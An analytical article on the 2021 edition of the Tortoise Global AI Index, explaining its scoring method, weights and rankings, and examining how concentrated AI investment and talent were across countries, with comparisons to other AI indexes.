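# The Tortoise Global AI Index of 2021: its rankings and what it found about the concentration of AI capacity

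## What the index measures and how it scores a country

The Global AI Index ranks countries by their capacity to develop and use artificial intelligence. Tortoise Media, a British news company, first published it in December 2019 and has revised it several times since. The late 2021 edition covered 62 countries and ranked the United States first, China second and the United Kingdom third. It is a composite index. Its makers collect many measurements, called indicators, put them on a common scale, weight them by importance and add them into a single score. An indicator might be the number of data scientists in a country or the money its AI companies have raised.

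All these indicators are meant to capture "capacity". In *On The Global AI Index. Interview with Alexandra Mousavizadeh* (Zicari, 2020), Mousavizadeh, the economist who created the index, explained the term as a country's ability to generate and sustain AI solutions, now and in future. So the index mixes present activity, such as startups and research papers, with things that may lead to activity later, such as students and government plans. It leaves out ethics because her team saw no agreement on the most ethical way to develop AI. Chatham House (2023), the London foreign-policy institute, objected that capacity is an ambiguous concept, and that index makers can only gauge it through proxies that differ from one index to the next. That seems right, and it means there is no independent measurement of capacity to check a score against, so a reader who wants to know how far to trust the ranking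 has to examine how the index is constructed.

### Origin and editions

Mousavizadeh rated government debt at Moody's and directed the Legatum Institute's Prosperity Index before she joined Tortoise in 2018 to run its data team, Tortoise Intelligence. She told Zicari that the AI index began when three governments, which she did not name, asked for something detailed enough to help them set and track their national AI strategies.

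Before Tortoise ranked countries on AI, the consultancy Oxford Insights had published a Government AI Readiness Index since 2017, which assesses how well prepared governments are to use AI in public services. Tortoise's index had a wider subject. The Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) still lists it among the major indexes, with those of Oxford Insights, Stanford University and the International Monetary Fund.

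| Edition | Countries | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | 54 | 150 |
| December 2020 | 62 | 143 |
| Late 2021 | 62 | more than 120 |
| June 2023 | 62 | 111 |
| September 2024 | 83 | 122 |

Sources number the editions differently. INDIAai, the Indian government's AI portal, described the late-2021 edition as the fourth. But Cesareo and White called the 2023 edition the fourth in *The Global AI Index*, Tortoise's page for that edition, and Security Informed, a trade news site, announced the 2024 edition as the fifth. By the later count, the late-2021 edition was the third.

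An update planned for May 2021 may explain the inconsistent edition numbers. In April 2021, Mousavizadeh told Zicari (2021), in *On the new Tortoise Global AI Index. Interview with Alexandra Mousavizadeh*, that a revision due that May would include more indicators on diversity and a section on policy regulation. If Tortoise released the update and counted it as an edition, the late-2021 edition would be the fourth, and someone must have dropped the update from the count by 2023. This is a guess, because no trace of the update has turned up, so it is safer to identify editions by date than by number.

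Tortoise changed the list of indicators with each edition, so a country's score can move between editions because of changes in the country or in the index. Mousavizadeh, for example, attributed Israel's climb in the 2020 edition partly to better methods of counting developers.

### Which countries qualify

The first 54 countries in the index had all, in Mousavizadeh's description, lifted AI to the top of the national agenda in some way. A government could do this by publishing a strategy, appointing a minister for AI, or setting up institutes and partnerships with industry. Tortoise also needed some data on each country. In 2020 it added Armenia, Bahrain, Chile, Colombia, Greece, Slovakia, Slovenia and Vietnam, which had all recently published a national approach to AI.

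Selection depends on what governments have announced, so a country with many AI companies but no strategy could be left out. The country in 62nd place is last only among states that have declared an interest in AI, and well over a hundred others are unranked.

### What Tortoise counts

Tortoise groups the indicators into three pillars, which divide into seven sub-pillars. The table gives examples for each, mostly from the account of the 2019 edition in Erkkilä's *Global indicators and AI policy* (2023). No methodology report for the 2021 edition could be found, so the last column gives the weights from the June 2023 edition.

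| Pillar | Sub-pillar | Examples of what it covers | Weight in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Talent | Data scientists and machine learning engineers on LinkedIn; downloads of programming tools; science and IT graduates | 15% |
| Implementation | Infrastructure | Internet speed; supercomputers; 5G networks | 11% |
| Implementation | Operating environment | Visa rules; public trust in AI; data protection; open government data | 6% |
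| Innovation | Research | University rankings; citations; numbers of researchers | 26% |
| Innovation | Development | Work on basic platforms and algorithms; a part in setting international AI standards | 14% |
| Investment | Government strategy | National strategies; public spending commitments | 4% |
| Investment | Commercial ventures | AI startups and the funding they raise | 24% |

Mousavizadeh said in 2020 that three indicators affected the ranking most: the number of active data scientists, the number of researchers published in top journals, and total investment in AI companies. All three are totals, which favour big countries.

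She also said that nearly all the data were public, with one proprietary source, the company database Crunchbase. Tero Erkkilä, a political scientist at the University of Helsinki, counted 158 data items in the first edition, of December 2019, and sorted them by who had produced them. Corporations supplied 113, or 72%, national sources 22, intergovernmental organisations 16 and nonprofits seven. The mix may have shifted by 2021.

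The two descriptions are compatible because LinkedIn, GitHub (a site where programmers store and share code) and Google are companies, but much of the data they hold is publicly available. Still, the corporate share is unusual. Erkkilä found a corporate share of 31% in the Oxford Insights index and 8% in the Global Innovation Index, a long-running ranking that relies heavily on United Nations bodies and the World Bank.

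Platform data let Tortoise measure AI in particular. Erkkilä counts only three indicators specific to AI among the 42 in the Oxford Insights index, and the rest describe things like internet access and the quality of government. But using platform data makes Tortoise dependent on records that companies keep for their own purposes. According to Chatham House, more than a dozen of Tortoise's indicators rely on LinkedIn data that users largely enter themselves. This weakness mostly affects the talent figures.

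These sources miss some activity. When Zicari suggested to Mousavizadeh that the index did not capture Russia's military AI spending, she agreed, but argued that clandestine government work is a small part of the whole and seldom adds to a country's wider progress. She gave no estimate, and it is unclear what data could support one.

### Filling the gaps

About 4.5% of the values in the 2019 data were missing, or roughly 365 across 150 indicators and 54 countries. Tortoise considered training one statistical model to impute (fill in) them all, but decided it had too little data and used four rules instead.

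When a country's figure for an indicator is missing, Tortoise enters zero if that is the logical value. Mousavizadeh gave the example of Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions and gives its best competitors the title of Grandmaster. A country with no figure for Grandmasters has most likely never had one. For an indicator that does not depend on a country's population or economic output, Tortoise uses the mean or median of the other countries. If only an older figure exists, it uses that. If an indicator is clearly related to population, GDP or employment, Tortoise uses a regression model to predict the missing value from those.

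These rules are common, but they distort scores in different ways. Filling a gap with an average raises a weak country's score and lowers a strong one's. A prediction from GDP gives a country the value its economy would suggest, which hides the over- or underperformance that a reader of the ranking would want to see. With gaps at 4.5% overall, the effect on the leaders is probably slight. It could be larger at the bottom of the table if the gaps cluster there, but Mousavizadeh did not say how they were distributed.

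According to Upadhyay's *Global AI Index in a Glance*, by 2023 Tortoise was also using the most recent value available and excluding data from before 2016.

### From raw numbers to a score

A count of supercomputers and a percentage of people who trust AI cannot go into the same sum as they stand. Mousavizadeh named making the data comparable as one of the main challenges of the project, but gave no formula. The usual method is min-max scaling, which *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), from Stanford University, sets out for Stanford's own country ranking. Each value becomes a position between the lowest and the highest country:

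scaled value = 100 × (value − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

Min-max scaling gives the best country on an indicator 100 and the worst 0. If Tortoise uses a similar method, one very large country can push all the others towards the bottom of the scale, because scores depend on the gap between the best and worst countries. A country that scores zero is the lowest in the group, but it may still have some of what the indicator measures.

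The 2023 edition of the index multiplies a country's score on each of the seven sub-pillars by that sub-pillar's weight and adds the results, according to *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024).

Research and commercial ventures together make up half of the total weight, and talent brings the share to 65%. Government strategy, at 4%, has very little effect on a country's score. Because the score is a weighted sum, strength in one area can offset weakness in another at a fixed ratio. For example, one extra point on commercial ventures (24%) makes up for four points lost on operating environment (6%).

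Mousavizadeh's team based the 2019 weights on consultations with advisory boards and public discussions, which led to a consensus that talent, research and money mattered most. By 2023 Tortoise also considered how complete the data were, and cut the weight of indicators with many gaps. This is a sensible precaution against bad data, but it means that a weight of 6% could reflect either a judgement that something is unimportant or just that few countries keep records of it.

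The last step sets the leader at 100. In 2023 the United States scored 100 and China 62. The American score is not a perfect mark, as Upadhyay took it to be, and must come from rescaling the totals. A weighted sum of min-max values only reaches 100 if one country comes first on every indicator, and the United States does not. In the 2020 data, China had almost twice as many supercomputers as the United States.

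### A worked example

Two invented countries, Arden and Belmar, illustrate the scoring in a ranking of 62. Arden has 201,000 data scientists, the most of any country, Belmar has 41,000, and the lowest country has 1,000. Min-max scaling gives Arden 100 on this indicator and Belmar 100 × 40,000 ÷ 200,000, which is 20. Repeating this for every indicator and combining the results within each sub-pillar might produce the scores below. The 2023 weights then apply to these scores.

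| Sub-pillar | Weight | Arden | Belmar | Arden, weighted | Belmar, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | 0.15 | 90 | 40 | 13.5 | 6.0 |
| Infrastructure | 0.11 | 80 | 90 | 8.8 | 9.9 |
| Operating environment | 0.06 | 50 | 80 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Research | 0.26 | 95 | 50 | 24.7 | 13.0 |
| Development | 0.14 | 90 | 40 | 12.6 | 5.6 |
| Government strategy | 0.04 | 60 | 90 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Commercial ventures | 0.24 | 100 | 25 | 24.0 | 6.0 |
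| Total | 1.00 | | | 89.0 | 48.9 |

Arden leads the 62 countries, so its 89.0 becomes 100. Belmar's final score is 48.9 ÷ 89.0 × 100, or 54.9. Tortoise may rescale differently, for example by also setting the last country to 0, which would change Belmar's score but not its rank. Belmar beats Arden on three of the seven sub-pillars, two of them by 30 points, but gains only 4.1 weighted points from those leads.

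Now suppose both countries improve. Belmar's commercial score rises from 25 to 30, which lifts its total to 50.1. Arden gains 10 points on talent and 25 on operating environment, which lifts its total to 92.0. Belmar's new score is 50.1 ÷ 92.0 × 100, or 54.5, which is lower than before even though its total rose.

A score in this index measures how far a country is from the leader, not how much AI capacity it has, so a fall from one edition to the next does not show that a country has less capacity than before. The leader scores 100 every time, so its score does not reflect its own growth. Mousavizadeh said that the United States scored almost twice as highly as China in 2019. This is true of the scores, but it does not show that the United States had almost twice as much AI, because the scales start from the lowest-placed country.

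### Scale and intensity

A country's total score measures the scale of its AI capacity, which favours large countries. Tortoise also ranks countries by intensity, its term for AI capacity relative to population and the size of the economy. Mousavizadeh said in 2020 that the two rankings were very different. In 2023, Singapore, Israel and Switzerland led on intensity, while the United States and China led overall.

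The headline ranking combines measures of scale with some per-head indicators, which Mousavizadeh told Zicari in 2021 favour small countries. By her figures, Israel had three AI startups for every 100,000 people and the United States had five for every million, so Israel had six times as many per head. But the United States has more than thirty times Israel's population, so it had far more startups in total.

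Choosing how many measures of scale and how many of intensity to include is therefore a weighting decision, though it doesn't appear in the list of weights. No balance is obviously correct. A government should look at scale to see who will shape the technology, and probably at intensity to see whether its own policies are working. The headline score combines both kinds of measure, so it doesn't show either of these things clearly.

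### How much the weights matter

A country's position is open to dispute because the index's weights are a matter of choice. Mousavizadeh called them a "subjectively constructed set of weightings" but said her team's tests showed that they had little effect compared with the underlying values. She gave no results in the interview, and the tests do not appear to have been published, even though the OECD handbook on composite indicators, which she cited as a guide, makes sensitivity analysis one of its ten steps.

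Using the 2023 data, Campello and colleagues drew the seven weights at random many times and ranked the 62 countries each time. They then built a new ranking that placed one country above another if it ranked higher in most of the draws.

The United States and China stayed first and second, and Singapore stayed third with the ordinary weighted sum. The United Kingdom dropped from fourth to seventh, and Israel and Switzerland, seventh and ninth in Tortoise's ranking, fell out of the top ten. Across all 62 countries, the distance between the two rankings was about 0.30, on a scale from 0 for identical orders to 1 for reversed ones.

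Random weighting is a harsh test, since it produces many sets of weights that nobody would defend. But the same researchers found that moving even one percentage point of weight from operating environment to infrastructure made Canada and South Korea swap fifth and sixth place.

The correlations between the sub-pillars help to explain why Mousavizadeh could have been partly right. Talent, research, development and commercial ventures, which together hold 79% of the weight, correlate with one another across countries at 0.63 to 0.86. A country that does well on one tends to do well on the rest, so moving weight around among them shouldn't change the ranking much. The weight given to infrastructure, operating environment and government strategy matters more, because these three follow the group much more loosely. Tortoise gives them 21% between them, whereas random draws give them 43% on average,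 and that shift is probably why Britain loses its place.

Research has the largest weight and overlaps heavily with development and commercial ventures, so Campello and colleagues argue that the overall score counts some of the same strength twice. Correcting for this overlap using Tortoise's own weights left the top three unchanged, and the preferred version of the correction only swapped countries in adjacent places in the rest of the top ten.

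With equal weights, Arden still leads, but Belmar's score rises from 54.9 to 73.5. A change of weights can leave the order of countries intact while substantially shrinking or widening the gaps between them. A test that compares only ranks misses this, and newspapers and ministers quote the gaps too.

All of this concerns the 2023 edition, and nobody seems to have published the same test for 2021. If the 2021 data are similar, changing the weights would not alter the first two places in that year's ranking, but Britain's third place is much less secure.

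## The 2021 ranking and why countries moved

In late 2021 the United States, China and the United Kingdom held the first three places, as they had since 2019. JW Insights, a Chinese technology news site, reported that the United States scored 100 and China 62.9, up from 58.2, and that Canada came fourth and Israel fifth. Singapore came sixth, according to the news report *AI arms race*.

*Global drivers of artificial intelligence development* (Ojeda-Castro, Ojeda-Millán and colleagues, 2025) printed sub-pillar scores for all 62 countries. The data very probably come from the late-2021 edition, because the total scores in the same dataset, converted to a scale from 0 for the last country to 100 for the United States, give China 62.9, its score in that edition. However, the article does not name the edition, and it mentions 143 indicators, which was Tortoise's count for 2020. The British, Canadian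 and Israeli totals below come from the same conversion.

| Country | Rank | Total | Talent | Infrastructure | Operating environment | Research | Development | Government strategy | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 65 | 100 | 100 | 77 | 100 |
| China | 2 | 62.9 | 17 | 100 | 92 | 71 | 80 | 95 | 44 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 40.9 | 40 | 71 | 75 | 37 | 25 | 83 | 19 |
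| Canada | 4 | 40.2 | 31 | 77 | 94 | 31 | 26 | 100 | 15 |
| Israel | 5 | 39.9 | 36 | 68 | 82 | 33 | 28 | 44 | 27 |
| Singapore | 6 | – | 39 | 84 | 43 | 38 | 23 | 80 | 15 |
| South Korea | probably 7 | – | 15 | 85 | 69 | 27 | 77 | 88 | 5 |

Only one point separates third place from fifth. With the 2023 weights applied to these sub-pillar scores, Britain stays third, but the order of the next four changes to Israel, South Korea, Canada and Singapore. All five countries fall within 1.6 points of one another, so third to seventh place in 2021 was close to a tie. The same calculation suggests that Germany, the Netherlands and Australia filled the rest of the top ten, with France just behind.

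### Strengths and weaknesses of the first three

VentureBeat, summarising Tortoise's report, attributed the American lead to business activity, a large talent pool and research. China had strong infrastructure and an ambitious government strategy but fell behind on talent. Britain had good researchers and many AI startups but was weak in development and the operating environment, which included costly visas.

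The sub-pillar scores mostly support this. With the 2023 weights, China trails the United States by 33 points before rescaling, and talent and commercial ventures account for 26 of them. China ranks 24th on talent, below Iceland and Luxembourg. That rank can't reflect the number of people who work on AI, and is probably due in large part to per-head measures and the data sources. Mousavizadeh told Zicari in 2021 that Tortoise had added enrolment data from Coursera, an online-course company, because its other talent measures covered India, China and Russia less well.

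Britain's operating environment is weak only compared with its other results. It ranks 24th on that measure but scores ten points more than the United States.

### What makes a country move

A country can rise in the index because its AI activity has grown, as China's seems to have. JW Insights attributed China's gain in 2021 to more funding for its AI companies and a rapid increase in papers accepted by the IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes journals. Mousavizadeh had described a similar trend in the 2020 edition, with citations of leading Chinese computer scientists rising by 67% in a year.

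It is less clear how long China took to gain its 4.7 points. Zhang, in *Second-place China to overtake the US in global AI race*, reported that China scored 58.3 in the 2019 edition. If 58.2 was the 2020 score, China's score barely changed in the 2020 edition, even though Mousavizadeh called "China's rapid improvement" that edition's most striking result. Perhaps 58.2 is a slightly revised 2019 figure and the rise took two years.

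A country's rank can also change because Tortoise measures it differently. For the 2020 edition, Tortoise replaced an outdated source on open government data with one from the OECD, began to measure 5G coverage in finer detail, and added the Coursera figures. Sometimes it is hard to tell whether a number changed because of the country or because of the way it was measured. The count of British AI startups on Crunchbase fell from 529 to 338 in a year, and Mousavizadeh blamed the pandemic. But she also said that private AI funding across the 62 countries had held steady, so part of the fall may come from how Crunchbase lists companies.

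The balance between totals and per-head measures also matters, though mostly for how high a country ranks. Per-head indicators can explain why a small country ranks high, but they explain a rise only if Tortoise adds more of them or the country improves on them. Small countries move faster on these measures. For example, a hundred new startups would add about 11 per million people in Israel and 0.3 in the United States.

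### Israel's rise

All of this applies to Israel, which Mousavizadeh said had climbed from 12th to fifth. She pointed to more downloads of packages for the programming language R, more questions and answers on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and more code contributed on GitHub. She also attributed the rise partly to the number of per-head indicators and partly to revised methods that counted developers more accurately. She did not say how many of the seven places each cause explained, and nobody outside Tortoise can work it out without the 2019 data scored by the 2020 method.

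The dates conflict as well. Mousavizadeh said Israel was fifth in April 2021, when the latest edition was from December 2020. But VentureBeat and JW Insights reported in late 2021 that Israel had just taken fifth place from South Korea. Both accounts can be true only if South Korea overtook Israel in between, perhaps in the update planned for May 2021, and then lost the place again. The scores were close enough that small changes could have caused this. By Mousavizadeh's dating, Israel's big jump came in the 2020 edition, and the 2021 edition added little to it.

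Both news reports also gave Israel the highest AI funding per head, at $325,000 per million people. This must be a mistake, since it comes to 33 cents a person, or about $3 million for the whole country. The intended figure was probably $325 million per million people, or $325 a person, roughly twice the American level.

Mousavizadeh named the Netherlands as the biggest riser of the 2020 edition. It rose partly because it had more coding activity and high per-head talent scores, and partly because countries above it, such as Japan, slowed down. Finland rose in that edition because it had procured a very large supercomputer and its programmers had become more active.

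### A different ranking from the same winter

In January 2022 Oxford Insights published its own 2021 ranking, the Government AI Readiness Index, which covered 160 countries. Nextgov's *U.S. Tops Government AI Readiness Index* (2022) reported that the United States came first, followed by Singapore, the United Kingdom, Finland and the Netherlands. China was 15th.

This index is about public services, so it covers governance and ethics, digital capacity, and whether data are available and representative, according to Digital Watch's *2021 Government AI Readiness Index released*. Singapore scored highest on the government pillar, with 94.88 points, 6.4 more than the United States, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The institute also noted that China scored well above the world average on human capital and technological infrastructure, so it must have lost points elsewhere, most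 likely on governance or data.

The two indexes differ even in how they assess governments. On Tortoise's government strategy measure, China scores 95 and Singapore 80, because Tortoise counts plans and spending commitments, while Oxford Insights looks more at whether the state can deliver digital services. The two rankings are compatible, since China can be second in the world at producing AI and 15th in readiness to use it in public offices.

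Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool is a closer comparison, since it also measures a country's AI activity. Tech Brew's *AI investment more than doubled to $93.5 billion in 2021* (2022) reported that the tool's spring 2022 version ranked the United States first and China second, as Tortoise did, but put India third instead of Britain. In Tortoise's 2021 data, India is second to the United States on talent but fourth from last on infrastructure, and the 2023 weights would put it about 20th overall.

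### The later editions

Tortoise published no edition in 2022. *Is Israel Losing Its AI Talent?* (2025) explains that the sixth edition, published in 2025, appeared under the name of *The Observer*, a British Sunday newspaper that Tortoise had bought. Taiwan News reported that this edition covered 93 countries with 108 indicators. The table gives scores in brackets where news reports included them.

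| Rank | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States (100) | United States (100) | United States |
| 2 | China (62) | China (54) | China |
| 3 | Singapore (50) | Singapore (32) | Singapore |
| 4 | United Kingdom (42) | United Kingdom (30) | United Kingdom |
| 5 | Canada | France (28) | South Korea |
| 6 | South Korea | Germany and South Korea (27 each) | France |
| 7 | Israel | – | Israel |
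| 8 | Germany | Canada (26) | Canada |
| 9 | Switzerland | – | Germany |
| 10 | Finland | – | United Arab Emirates |

Singapore took third place from Britain in 2023 by gaining more than ten points, while Britain's score rose by about one. In early 2020 the World Economic Forum (2020), using Tortoise's data, had expected a group of smaller countries, including Singapore, Israel and Finland, to remain "middle-ranking AI economies". Singapore was seventh then, fell to tenth in the 2020 edition, and has been third since 2023.

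Growth can't explain all of that climb. IP Wave reported that in 2023 Singapore had at least 270 active AI startups per million people. In the 2020 edition, Israel led the world with about 30 per million, so Singapore had fewer. A ninefold rise in under three years is hard to believe, and Tortoise or its source probably changed what it counted as an AI startup.

The British result for 2023 also shows how much per-head measures matter. Government Transformation's *UK ranks fourth in Global AI index* gives Britain 34.6 for scale, 52.8 for intensity and 42 overall. If the overall score is a weighted average of the other two, scale has a weight of about 60%. Britain came fifth on talent, research and commercial ventures but 24th on infrastructure and 40th on operating environment, where it had ranked 24th in the 2021 data.

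In 2024 every country near the top fell further behind the United States in score. China's score fell by 8 points, Britain's by 12 and Singapore's by 18, yet all three kept their ranks. The United States may have advanced faster than the others during the boom in generative AI. But Tortoise also added 21 countries and new indicators that year, which could also have changed the scores. Separating the two effects would require rescoring the 2023 data by the new method.

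Some countries lower in the ranking moved a long way. Saudi Arabia rose 17 places to 14th in 2024, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia maintains lead in AI government strategy* (2024). The United Arab Emirates rose from 28th in 2023, according to Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia leads AI global index strategy, Israel tops Mideast rankings* (2023), to tenth in 2025. The Netherlands, which rose sharply in 2020, was 13th by 2025, according to Comland's *Global AI Index 2025*.

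### Has China caught up?

When Tortoise launched the index in December 2019, it reported that unnamed experts predicted China would overtake the United States in five to ten years at current growth rates. That period runs from the end of 2024 to the end of 2029, so it has three years left.

China has not yet overtaken the United States on any of the broad indexes discussed here. The United States led Tortoise's rankings in 2024 and 2025. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) found in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* that the United States had led Stanford's ranking every year since 2018. It led again in the 2025 version, and AIgazine's *US tops 2025 AI rankings with 78.60 score as 36 countries compete* gives the scores. It also leads the Global AI Innovation Index, which a Chinese state institute compiles with Peking University. Liu (2026) reported the latest results in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*.

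| Index | Countries | United States | China | China as a share of the US score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tortoise, 2024 | 83 | 100 | 54 | 54% |
| Stanford, 2025 | 36 | 78.60 | 36.95 | 47% |
| Chinese index, 2026 | 46 | 78.44 | 60.49 | 77% |

Scores from different indices in the table can't be compared directly. Tortoise sets the leader's score to 100, and the other two do not. Dividing by the American score, as in the last column, removes that difference, but each index still has its own indicators, weights and rule for what counts as zero. The Chinese index, for instance, has a whole section on international cooperation, and Stanford's includes public opinion and diversity. The table therefore doesn't show that China fell from 62.9 in 2021 to 60.49 in 2026, or that Stanford and the Chinese institute agree about the United States because their American scores nearly match. WITSA (2026), an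 IT industry association, has launched an unrelated index that is also called the "Global AI Index", which covers 128 economies and has its own scale from 0 to 100.

Comparing an index with its own earlier editions is safer, provided its method has not changed much. Tortoise scored China at 58.3 in 2019, 62.9 in 2021, 62 in 2023 and 54 in 2024. China did not steadily gain on the United States in these scores, though changes in method make the last fall hard to interpret. In the Chinese index, the gap between the two countries narrowed from 22.02 points for 2023 to 19.96 for 2024 and 17.95 for 2025. At that pace, China would catch up around 2034, five years after the prediction's deadline.

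Three years of data are a weak basis for projecting a linear trend, and the gap between China and the United States is narrowing in some areas and widening in others. Liu reports that China gained more than ten points on the United States in several indicators, including the number of influential machine-learning models and activity in open-source projects. But the United States still has more computing power for AI and more highly cited papers at the top conferences, and its lead in venture capital grew.

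China's standing also depends on whether an index uses totals or per-person figures. Industrial robots are an extreme case. According to Fierce Network's opinion piece *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index*, China has only 166 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, compared with 818 in Singapore, but it operates about two million in total and installed 54% of the world's new ones in 2024.

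## How concentrated AI investment and talent were

By Tortoise's count, American companies raised about two-thirds of the money invested in AI companies in 2021. INDIAai reported that worldwide investment rose from $36 billion in 2020 to $77.5 billion in 2021, of which $51 billion went to American companies. Chinese companies raised just under $9 billion, according to JW Insights.

| | Funding in 2021 | Share (rounded) |
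|---|---|---|
| United States | $51 billion | 66% |
| China | just under $9 billion | 12% |
| All other countries | about $17.5 billion | 23% |

If the last row covers only the other 60 countries in the index, they raised an average of about $290 million each.

### What Tortoise counted

The total covers what AI companies raised from investors, and the data almost certainly come from Crunchbase. It leaves out what large technology companies spend on their own AI work. Mousavizadeh told Zicari in 2021 that Amazon had spent about $36 billion on research, development and infrastructure in 2019, which is as much as investors put into all the world's AI companies in 2020. Only part of Amazon's spending went to AI, but most companies that spend on this scale are American, so the funding total probably understates the American lead.

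Tortoise published its figures before the end of 2021, and JW Insights described the Chinese total as money raised "so far in 2021". The reported 115% increase therefore seems to compare part of 2021 with all of 2020, in which case the full-year increase was larger.

VentureBeat reported that this was the largest annual growth in AI investment for at least two decades. That may be wrong, since the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, shows that investment also more than doubled between 2013 and 2014.

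### Why Stanford's total is higher

Stanford HAI put private investment in AI at $93.5 billion for the whole of 2021, $16 billion more than Tortoise did. Other counts were lower. MIDA's *Investment in AI start-ups hit record high of US$59b in 2021* (2022) reports Crunchbase's own total, and Institutional Investor's *Tiger Global Was the Biggest Investor in AI* reports one from CB Insights, which also tracks startups. The lowest is in *Global 2021 AI Venture Capital Investment Nears 2019 Historical High* (2022), from the technology research firm ABI Research.

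| Who counted | 2020 | 2021 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABI Research | $15 billion | $22.3 billion | 49% |
| Crunchbase | $28 billion | $59 billion | 111% |
| CB Insights | – | $66.8 billion | about 100% |
| Tortoise | $36 billion | $77.5 billion | 115% |
| Stanford HAI | – | $93.5 billion | more than 100% |

Four of the five agree that investment roughly doubled. Their totals differ because they define AI companies differently and count different deals. Even Crunchbase's own total is $18 billion below Tortoise's, so Tortoise must have counted more companies as AI companies or included more kinds of funding.

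Stanford HAI's data come from NetBase Quid, an analytics company. Quid searches company descriptions for terms such as "machine learning" and keeps companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. It counts private sales of new shares or debt. Its figures come from the financial database Capital IQ, or from Crunchbase for companies that Capital IQ lacks. Mergers, public offerings and minority stakes are counted separately, and including them would raise the 2021 total to $176 billion.

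Comparing the two counts by country shows where the $16 billion comes from.

| | Tortoise | Stanford HAI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $51 billion | $52.9 billion | $1.9 billion |
| China | $9 billion | $17.2 billion | $8.2 billion |
| All other countries | $17.5 billion | $23.4 billion | $5.9 billion |

Chinese funding accounts for about half of the gap between Tortoise's and Stanford HAI's totals. Stanford HAI's figure is about 90% higher than Tortoise's for China, but only 4% higher for the United States. The weeks missing from Tortoise's year can't explain this difference, because including them would have raised both countries' figures by a similar proportion. A more likely explanation is that Capital IQ records Chinese deals that Crunchbase misses.

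In Stanford HAI's figures, the American share was 57% and China's was 18%. The two counts are much closer on the countries' combined share, which was 77% for Tortoise and 75% for Stanford HAI. The next 13 countries bring Stanford HAI's total to 96%, leaving 4% for the rest of the world.

### Larger deals

Money was also concentrating in fewer companies. Stanford HAI's count of newly funded AI companies fell from 1,051 in 2019 to 746 in 2021. The number of funding rounds under $50 million barely changed between 2020 and 2021, but rounds of $100 million or more rose from 97 to 250. Those 250 rounds made up 8% of all rounds in 2021 but must have raised at least $33.5 billion, over a third of the year's total. Ray Perrault, one of the report's authors, told Tech Brew that the figures did not show how much easier it had become for small startups to get funding.

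The United States had 299 of the 746 newly funded companies, or 40%. This is well below its share of the money, so larger deals seem to explain much of its lead in investment.

### Which industries raised the money

INDIAai reported that 31% of worldwide funding in Tortoise's data went to transport companies, 10% to health, 6% to financial technology and 4% to privacy and security. In China, just over half went to transport. The largest funding rounds in China were for HT Aero, which was developing autonomous flying vehicles, and Momenta, a self-driving car company. Of the funding for British companies, 20% went to health, twice the worldwide share.

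Transport received half of China's AI funding, or about $4.5 billion, and 31% of AI funding worldwide, or $24 billion. China was a clear leader in transport, as INDIAai called it, only in the share of its own funding that went to the sector. Companies in other countries received about four-fifths of the transport money.

These percentages also depend on how Tortoise sorted companies into industries. Stanford HAI recorded only $8.1 billion for autonomous vehicles, or 9% of its total. Its largest category was data management and cloud computing. Tortoise's transport category probably included many companies that do not make self-driving vehicles.

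### How China's score rose while its share fell

JW Insights reported that funding for Chinese AI companies grew by 20%. That implies funding of about $7.5 billion in 2020, or 21% of the worldwide total. China's share then fell to 12%, but its index score rose from 58.2 to 62.9.

Both can be true because funding is only one of more than 120 indicators. In a hypothetical example, total funding has 6% of the weight in the index, a quarter of what Campello and colleagues list for commercial ventures as a whole in 2023, and American companies raised two-thirds of the worldwide total in 2020, or $24 billion. With min-max scaling and a lowest value near zero, China's score on this indicator would fall from 31 to 18. This would lower its overall score by 0.8 points, which it could recover by gaining about three points on research, which has 26% of the weight.

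China was doing well on research. Mousavizadeh told Zicari that the IEEE was accepting seven times as many AI papers from Chinese academics as from American ones.

China's loss of share may also be smaller than it looks, because Tortoise seems to have missed much Chinese funding. Private investment figures also probably understate China's spending, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), because government guidance funds, which invest state money in companies, put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. That averages about $8 billion a year, close to Tortoise's total for China in 2021. Some of this state money may already be in the private totals, though, since Quid's data include investments by governments.

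### Israel's funding per head

The figure of $325,000 for every million people, said to put Israel first in the world, can't be right as printed. It works out at 33 cents a person, compared with about $154 in the United States. Israel may still have led if the intended figure was $325 a person.

*Financing "The New Oil"*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts Israel's population at about 9.6 million. At $325 a person, Israeli companies would have raised $3.1 billion. Stanford HAI's figure for 2021 is lower, at $2.41 billion, or about $250 a person. On the same data, Singapore raised about $170 a person, the United States $159 and Britain about $70.

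So $325 is the right order of magnitude, and Israel ranks first among these countries on either figure. The remaining difference is no larger than expected, given that the two counts differ by $16 billion worldwide.

### What the talent data measured

Tortoise does not seem to have published each country's share of the world's AI specialists, so there is no talent figure comparable to the 66% for investment. The United States scored 100 for talent, India came second, Britain scored 40 and China 17. These scores combine totals with per-head measures, so they cannot be converted into shares. Israel ranked fifth on talent in the edition that covered 54 countries, according to CTech's *In the global AI arms race*, but it probably did not have the fifth-largest AI workforce.

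Much of the data came from websites that programmers and job-seekers use, such as LinkedIn, Kaggle, Stack Overflow and GitHub. Tortoise counted code contributions on GitHub and the "stars" that users give to projects they like.

A count of AI specialists on LinkedIn depends on how popular the site is in a country as well as on how many specialists the country has. If two countries had 100,000 specialists each, and 80% used LinkedIn in the first but 10% in the second, the count would be 80,000 for the first and 10,000 for the second. The second country would appear to have an eighth of the first's talent.

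China is an example of this problem. Stanford HAI's 2022 report also used LinkedIn data, but normally included only countries where the site covered at least 40% of the workforce. China and India fell short of that, but the report included them because of their importance and warned that their data might give an incomplete picture.

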